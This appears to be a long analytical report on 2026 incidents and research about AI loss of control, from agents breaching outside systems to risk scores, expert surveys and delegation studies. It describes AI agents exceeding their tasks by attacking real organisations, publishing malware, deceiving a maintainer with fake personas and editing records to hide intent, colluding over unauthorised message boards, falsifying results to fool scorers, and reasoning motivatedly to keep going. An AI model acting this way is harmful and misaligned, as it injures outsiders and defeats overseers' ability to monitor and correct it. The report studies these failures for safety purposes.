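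OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and security staff rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages. But the people leading that response didn't know about the message board, so the tests resumed, and the agents had a new board by July 8.

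METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how far the security breach went. Outsiders have mostly OpenAI's own account of both.

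In June an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in Information Age, the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay matters because an organisation can't check for damage or fix the vulnerability until it knows about a breach.

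### Anthropic's tests that were supposed to be offline

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described Claude models breaking into the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

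| Model | What it did beyond its task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python programs, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | 15 outside systems installed the software. PyPI removed it within an hour, and the session timed out while the model was preparing more |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, in four separate runs | The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
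| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated outsiders | The model stopped when it realised that the systems were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | No worse than the other three, in Anthropic's preliminary judgement |

The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic discovered them only afterwards, by searching transcripts. The research model may also have stopped by chance. When Anthropic replayed the episode from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking.

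Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. By September it had changed its view, mainly because of Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way only about 1% of the time.

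The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the attack. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that its conduct was misaligned and reckless. The company found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

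### The UK test and its replay

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on practice networks. In 10 of these runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

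In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake people to press the project's maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. On July 28, three days after the first of these actions, the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They found no resulting harm, but wrote that the margin for avoiding it was sometimes narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

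In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduced a replay of this attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains how the replay worked. On long tasks, an agent regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary that fits in its context. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added facts to it, and let the model continue from there. A second model simulated the results of the first model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

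The researchers added as many as 16 facts stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued attacking in every sample. When the researchers instead stopped and asked it about the attack, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When they also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

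Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was not evidence either way. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task.

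Anthropic's replays of its own Mythos 5 incident were somewhat more encouraging. When one unambiguous line stated that the server was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded its software by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the context, but only 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own work followed it.

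This is a problem for the argument that people control a model through its inputs. The reminder was still in the context, but so was a growing amount of text the model had produced while pursuing its plan. In a run of a thousand steps, people write very little of the model's input.

### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the break-in a "rogue AI incident". Techdirt writer Glyn Moody objects to calling the agents rogue. If "rogue" means abandoning an assignment to pursue aims of one's own, the evidence largely supports him. Mythos 5 was still trying to find its flag when it deceived strangers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get a passing score. UK AISI also stresses that its agents didn't break out of anything, since it had given them the internet connection.

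The Hugging Face agents are a partial exception. OpenAI found that some of them stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials for the group. METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. This resembles Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that agents with different goals would find the same resources useful. But nearly all of these agents had the same goal, finding a way to pass impossible tasks, so their behavior is only weak evidence that agents with unrelated goals would act the same way.

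Mueller blames such conduct on faulty instructions, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. Some of the UK prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within its remit. Nobody had told the UK agents not to deceive people, or told Anthropic's models which systems were off limits. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* is similarly sceptical, arguing that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's incidents would have happened without prompting and that it's unclear whether the models were escaping on their own.

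Faulty instructions can't fully explain the incidents, though. In some UK runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and targeted outsiders anyway. In the replay, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit instruction not to. People also don't normally need to list everything that is forbidden, just as a company that tells a salesperson to win a contract doesn't add that burglary isn't allowed. UK AISI had thought it could leave such things unsaid because developers train models to behave well.

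The dispute between Mueller and Anthropic is partly about words. A model that does what its instructions literally permit, when its users plainly wanted something else, has followed faulty instructions and is also misaligned. In practice, they disagree about whether better instructions would fix the problem. In the replays, better instructions prevented most of the attacks, but that is not enough for a system that runs thousands of times.

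### Which limits held

Anthropic relied on its tests being offline, but they were online. Defenders of the limits argument can fairly attribute these four incidents to a failure to apply limits rather than to the limits themselves. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four, and its tests suggest that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three it studied in depth.

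UK AISI had decided not to restrict internet access, so it was relying on the model's training to protect outsiders, which failed to do so. OpenAI's findings suggest how training can go wrong. During one of the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack, elaborate cheating became more common and earned rewards, which reinforced it. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more frequent. People had chosen the tasks and the scoring, but they hadn't meant to teach either behaviour. Anthropic looked for a similar cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no definite one.

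The Hugging Face break-in is the hardest case for the limits argument, because OpenAI's agents got out of the sandboxes it had put them in. The sandboxes were never really closed, since they were connected to a shared service that was itself connected to the internet, but OpenAI thought they were closed enough. An agent usually needs some connection to other software to do useful work, and thousands of agents had reason to look for flaws in this one. People can foresee what a limit will prevent only if they know its flaws.

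People regained control in all of these cases, so none was a loss of control in the narrow sense. OpenAI and UK AISI could stop the runs once they knew what was happening. That would not have stopped a model that had copied itself to computers elsewhere.

The companies took much longer to notice these incidents than to stop them. OpenAI raised the alarm 11 days after the second message board appeared, and almost two months after one of its teams had first seen agents communicating. Anthropic found its January incident about seven months after it happened.

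Better monitoring could shorten these delays. Anthropic has tested several kinds, and its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. METR also found that the agents at OpenAI had falsified results in about 7% of the transcripts, although the falsifications were small and easy to spot. Greenblatt adds that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

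OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, agreed in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence and added that it "might be the last one we get".

### Newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios like the UK incident and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted attack |
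|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's models went beyond their tasks much less often after Mythos 5, according to the company's own tests. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, in Help Net Security, reported that when Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Some of this improvement may come from newer models recognising tests more often. Results also vary with the test. When Anthropic recreated its own Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80%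 for Mythos 5.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more attacks from OpenAI's Astra than from either of the two earlier models. The comparison is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs Astra wrote, correctly, that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but this is limited reassurance because it mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. A more capable model that reasoned as GPT-5.5 did might have overcome those obstacles.

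### What disclosed cases can't show about frequency

Outsiders know about these incidents because somebody looked for them, found them and chose to publish them. Attacks that nobody noticed are missing from the public record, and a developer that searches its records thoroughly will seem to have worse models than one that never searches. Järviniemi and colleagues list further incidents with models from Meta and Google, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

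Anthropic made the largest known search for such incidents. After its first scan missed the January incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million isn't the chance that a model will attack outsiders, because in most of those transcripts the model lacked a hacking task, an internet connection, or both.

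The UK test found a much higher rate, 9 of 43 runs or about 21%, for one model with internet access, no filters and a very hard task. The true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they weren't fully independent because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The rate also can't be applied to ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people ask a model to hack anything. UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

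METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones. To calculate how often they occur, companies would also have to count the runs in which an agent could have gone beyond its task but didn't.

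## Risk scores and surveys of experts

No one can tell from disclosed incidents how likely loss of control is. A real loss of control would be better evidence, but it would come too late to use. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the risk in advance, either by testing models for warning signs or by asking experts.

### A loss-of-control score

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, borrow an idea from criminology: people do harm when they have a motive and the means, and nothing effective stops them. They score a model from 0 to 1 on misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E), and multiply:

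LoC = M × C × E

The researchers split the three factors into 13 aspects and measured them with 29 tasks. For example, motive includes self-preservation, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and capability includes hacking. Each factor's score is the average of its aspects' scores.

Because the factors are multiplied, one low factor lowers the whole score. A model with 0.8 on all three factors scores 0.51. If its motive score were 0.1, the total would drop to 0.06, whereas a plain average would be 0.57. This fits the limits argument, in which bad goals matter little if a model can't act on them unnoticed.

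Averaging within each factor is harder to justify. A model that scores 1 on one of the five kinds of evasion and 0 on the other four gets 0.2 for evasion, the same as a model that scores 0.2 on all five. The first could be far more dangerous, because one reliable way of escaping notice is enough. Some tasks are also odd measures of motive. In one, a model gets a higher risk score for "curiosity" the more often it asks a user to clarify an ambiguous request, although most users would welcome the question.

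The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are not probabilities, and they look small partly because each is the product of three fractions. A model with 0.5 on every factor would score only 0.125. Huang and colleagues consider the scores too low to suggest that loss of control is close, but they have no real case from which to work out what score would be dangerous.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in simulations, so the scores didn't depend on ability alone. Three of the models could answer with or without written reasoning, and reasoning raised their scores for both capability and misaligned motive. The models recognised monitoring much more often than they acted against it. Their average score was 0.71 for awareness of their situation and 0.21 for sabotaging the monitor.

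### Predicting simulated failures

To test whether the score predicts anything, the researchers built 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, for a total of 400 simulated cases. In one scenario, an agent that was short of memory could free some by shutting down another agent's program. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and a monitor, the older OpenAI model GPT-4.1, missed it.

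Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With only 13 models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.95. Even that range may be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the models were independent, and five of them belong to the same Qwen family. When Huang and colleagues looked at each model in each scenario separately, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at identifying which situations will make a given model fail.

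Part of the agreement was built in, because each scenario combined one aspect from each of the three factors. The researchers were therefore comparing models' results on the parts with their results on combinations of the same parts. The comparison is still useful because the separate tests are cheaper to run than long simulations. But some scenarios also pushed the agent towards the harm. In one, the agent's instructions were to keep a hidden copy of malicious software that the user had asked it to delete. An agent that kept the copy was obeying instructions, which is a different failing from pursuing a goal of its own.

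None of the 400 cases was a loss of control, because the researchers could end any simulation at any time. In a real case, the outcome would also depend on how soon the operator noticed, whether the system had copied itself elsewhere, and whether people were willing to shut down the computers it was running on. The score leaves out these factors, which depend at least as much on the people and computers around the model as on the model itself. It could therefore help people choose between models, but it can't be used to predict how often they will lose control of one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score only in contained simulations, and they want more realistic ones.

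The score may be more useful for diagnosing a model's weaknesses. Qwen3.5-27B failed 32% of the cases. The researchers trained it further on the three motives where it had scored worst, and the rate fell to 25%. Training it on all five motives lowered the rate no further and hurt its mathematics and programming more. Warning the monitor about the model's particular strengths in evasion, without any retraining, lowered the rate to 30%, and combining the warning with retraining lowered it to 22%. This is modest support for the fifth step of the limits argument, because people found a model's weaknesses by testing and corrected some of them, though the model still failed more than a fifth of the cases.

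### When models recognise the test

OpenAI reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. These changes make any score based on tests harder to interpret.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of the runs it classifies as real and 2% of those it classifies as tests. If it identifies 40% of tests as tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 19%. If its successor has the same two rates but identifies 90% of tests, testers will measure about 5%, even though the successor is no safer.

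Whether models behave better or worse when they recognize a test seems to depend on what they think the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so those tests overstated the risk. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and lying to it about what the test measured changed them in the opposite direction.

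A small experiment on one of Anthropic's models points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. It is compatible with OpenAI's result, since the added line both announced a test and hinted at what the test measured.

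So nobody can apply a standard correction to a test score, and Anthropic's own figures don't provide one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company judged that awareness of being in a test had influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

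Recognizing that it is being monitored can also raise or lower a model's score on Huang and colleagues' measure. A model gets a higher evasion score for noticing the monitoring, but a lower motive score if it then behaves well because it noticed. Two models with the same total could therefore behave very differently when they think they aren't being monitored.

OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between tests and real use. This should work for behaviour common enough to show up in ordinary records, but it can't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, which is the case where people most need the tests to be right.

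### What experts disagree about

Surveys avoid this problem by asking people instead of testing models. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

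| Statement | Share agreeing | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
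| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Respondents who expected AIs to remain tools without goals were also more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that people can always switch an AI off. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool" and the opposing one "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The first corresponds roughly to the limits argument, and the second to the theory that many different goals lead to power-seeking.

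Field's two groups look less sharply divided in his data than *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests by describing them as polarised camps. He counted two beliefs as linked even if their correlation was only 0.25, which is weak enough to allow for many mixed views. And since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated while 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because someone can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

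The first statement in the table is the closest to the strong claim in the limits argument, and only about a third of respondents accepted it. But the statement includes the word "always", so someone who thinks switching off an AI would work 999 times in a thousand should disagree with it, as should someone who thinks it would never work.

Field emailed about 1,090 people, and roughly one in ten replied. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 35% could easily be off by nine percentage points. The safety researchers' averages are even less reliable, because they come from about ten people at most, mainly participants in the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

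#### Whether sceptics just haven't read the arguments

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. In his sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew the term well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

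This may be partly right, but worrying about AI could just as easily lead people to read about it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated. In a better test of his explanation, Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for the ratings again. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance, and the warnings had little more effect than the news article. The experiment could have missed a real effect, because the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached that stage. Still, it doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments to them.

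The most worried respondents had a gap of their own. They knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning methods.

### Surveys about general intelligence

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Field found a similar result, with 27% agreeing that existing methods can produce AGI.

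Salvaggio takes the AAAI result as a reason to doubt that AGI is close. But the question was about a method, not a date, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within a few years from a new approach. It also isn't clear what counted as a current approach. Reasoning models had been public for only a few months, and respondents may have disagreed about whether training them was more scaling or something new. The answers also matter less for control than they seem to, because a system needn't be generally intelligent to become uncontrollable.

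In the same survey, 77% of respondents preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. This is a preference about what the field should do, and people on either side of the argument over limits could share it.

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers in an older and much larger study, published in 2024. According to Field, roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI above 10%. Field warns that results only a few years old may no longer hold, since ChatGPT's release changed how researchers saw progress. All three surveys predate the mathematical proofs and the break-ins of 2026.

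### What a probability of doom measures

Individual experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), cover almost the whole possible range. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists 0% for Yann LeCun, about 50% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. The paper builds scenarios to match these estimates but makes no prediction of its own.

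Estimates of the probability of "doom" vary partly because people use the word for different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that it can mean human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of any of them. An estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction within ten years doesn't conflict with a different estimate of the chance that it will ever cause a collapse.

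Experts who disagree only moderately about each step of an argument can also reach very different final estimates. MIRI's argument for expecting human extinction has four steps, from AI surpassing people to AI killing them. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 66% for all four. At 50% per step the result is 6%, and at 10% it is one in ten thousand. Asking experts about each step separately would reveal much more about their disagreement than asking only for the final number. The responses to Field's statements are a start, since they show that respondents disagree about whether AIs will have goals and whether people can switch them off.

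We cannot learn the true probability that advanced AI will become uncontrollable from surveys of experts. Doctors can estimate a patient's chance of surviving an operation from the outcomes of many similar operations, but we have no such record of civilisations building advanced AI. Averaging researchers' guesses cancels out their individual errors but not the errors they share, and people who are good at building models may not be good at forecasting how those models will affect the world.

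These estimates will also take a long time to check against events. Jacob Coxon put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%. Someone who put it at 1% would also expect the decade to pass safely, so a safe decade would do little to show whose estimate was better. Their forecasts would differ much more about earlier and more common events, such as whether models will copy themselves to outside computers and stay there, or whether a developer will try to shut down a system and fail.

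## What happens when decisions are handed to models

The idea that models have limits can support arguments both for and against delegation, or giving a model the authority to make or carry out a decision. If training data, inputs and output channels keep a model within bounds, people have less reason to withhold decisions from it. But if a model's abilities stop where its training data stop, it may fail in a new situation, so people shouldn't let it decide alone.

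Each piece of advice is right about a different kind of limit. Limits on a model's permissions cap the damage from a bad decision, whereas limits on its abilities make bad decisions more likely. If p is the chance of an error and L is what an error costs,

average loss per decision = p × L

If a model makes one error per 1,000 decisions, the average loss is 10 cents per decision when each error costs $100, and $10,000 per decision when each error costs $10 million.

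| Cost of one error | Average loss per decision, at one error in 1,000 | Error rate that would keep the average loss at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 cents | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10,000 | $10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $10 million | $10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The authority people grant a model therefore matters as much as its error rate, and is much easier to change. An owner can raise a model's spending limit in a minute, but making the model accurate enough for the bottom row of the table would require eliminating all but one in 100,000 of its errors.

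Nobody knows p in advance, either. Developers measure it on past cases, and it can be much higher on new ones. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of the health-records company Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in those tests it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

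Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes because they share the same weights. Whatever misleads one copy may mislead them all, whereas a thousand bank clerks have different blind spots. If a bank's model is right on 999 days out of 1,000 and wrong about everything on the other day, its error rate is one in 1,000, but that one day's errors might make the bank fail.

### Whether a person catches the mistakes

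The obvious precaution is to have a person decide whether to follow the model's recommendations, but this only helps if the person notices the bad ones. People can rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, which researchers call automation bias, or ignore a machine that deserves more trust, which they call algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in a military setting. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the recommendations were wrong. With AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew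 the most. The researchers think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so the figures measure reliance on AI, not over-reliance.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. They ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages are low partly because the AI was often right. For trials where it was wrong, the researchers estimate that the public made this mistake about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences such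 as age.

The cadets' training may explain the difference, though they were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, about what they would get by guessing between two options. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. That mistake can be just as deadly. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew disregarded the identification and shot the aircraft down.

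Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people make more of these errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a model errs once in 100 decisions and a watchful reviewer catches 90% of the errors. One decision in 1,000 then goes wrong. If a better model errs once in 1,000 decisions, but its reviewer has stopped paying attention and catches only 20% of the errors, one decision in 1,250 goes wrong. The model's error rate has fallen by 90%, but the rate of wrong decisions has fallen by only a fifth.

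Training and design can help reduce automation bias, according to a study of accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air defences (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). But a company can't assume it has kept control of a decision just because somebody clicks "approve".

### What people ask machines to do

Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the numbers they reported from a series of die rolls, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to tell a machine how to report them.

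| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the cheating. The last figure may exaggerate this, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have counted as honest only about 14% of the time. But relabelling the dial to make the choice clearer gave similar results, which suggests that most participants knew what they were doing.

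The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model. People requested similar amounts of cheating from both, but the models complied far more often. Across the die-roll task and a similar one about paying tax, the models carried out roughly 60% to 95% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40%, even though refusing cost them money. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the request reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did.

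The sums were tiny, and the models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, so newer ones may refuse more often. But the experiment identifies a safeguard that organisations rarely think about, the willingness of some employees to refuse instructions. Replacing those employees with obedient models gives an organisation more control over its agents while leaving everyone else less protected from the organisation.

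People also hand personal decisions to models. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. Some users asked Claude to write complete romantic messages and tell them when to send them, and apparently sent them word for word. Some later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me".

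Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. These figures are rough, because Claude itself classified the conversations and the researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards.

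The researchers also found that users rated the worrying conversations more highly than average. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. Companies also can't rely on users' complaints to learn when a model has taken over too much of their judgement.

### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Mistakes in military decisions are among the most harmful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a list of actions running from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one action and take another.

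| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games that reached all-out nuclear war through its moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, each time because it chose a lesser nuclear step and the simulation turned this into all-out war to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, however badly it was losing.

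We can't infer from these results how often a model advising a real government would recommend nuclear weapons. No people played the same games for comparison, and people might also use nuclear weapons more readily in a game. The instructions also encouraged boldness by describing one of the leaders as unpredictable. However, Payne cites an earlier study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

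The games show more convincingly how much a model's behaviour can depend on a detail of the situation. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, real crises usually have deadlines, and anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without one would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious.

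### Whether unreliability keeps people in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to learn these lessons without a catastrophe. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but distinguish capability from power, which people can withhold. They write that companies will be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from beginning to end, but that the resulting risks will act as "a natural check against ceding too much control." In their view, an organisation won't hand an important decision to a system that has failed at less important ones, and poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

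Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to approve every action an AI system takes. They argue that in most cases, this either leads the person to approve actions without checking them or makes the company lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on AI's power are outside the systems, so a model can't overcome them by improving its own design. This is a better argument that AI is limited than one based on training data, because people can inspect these outside limits.

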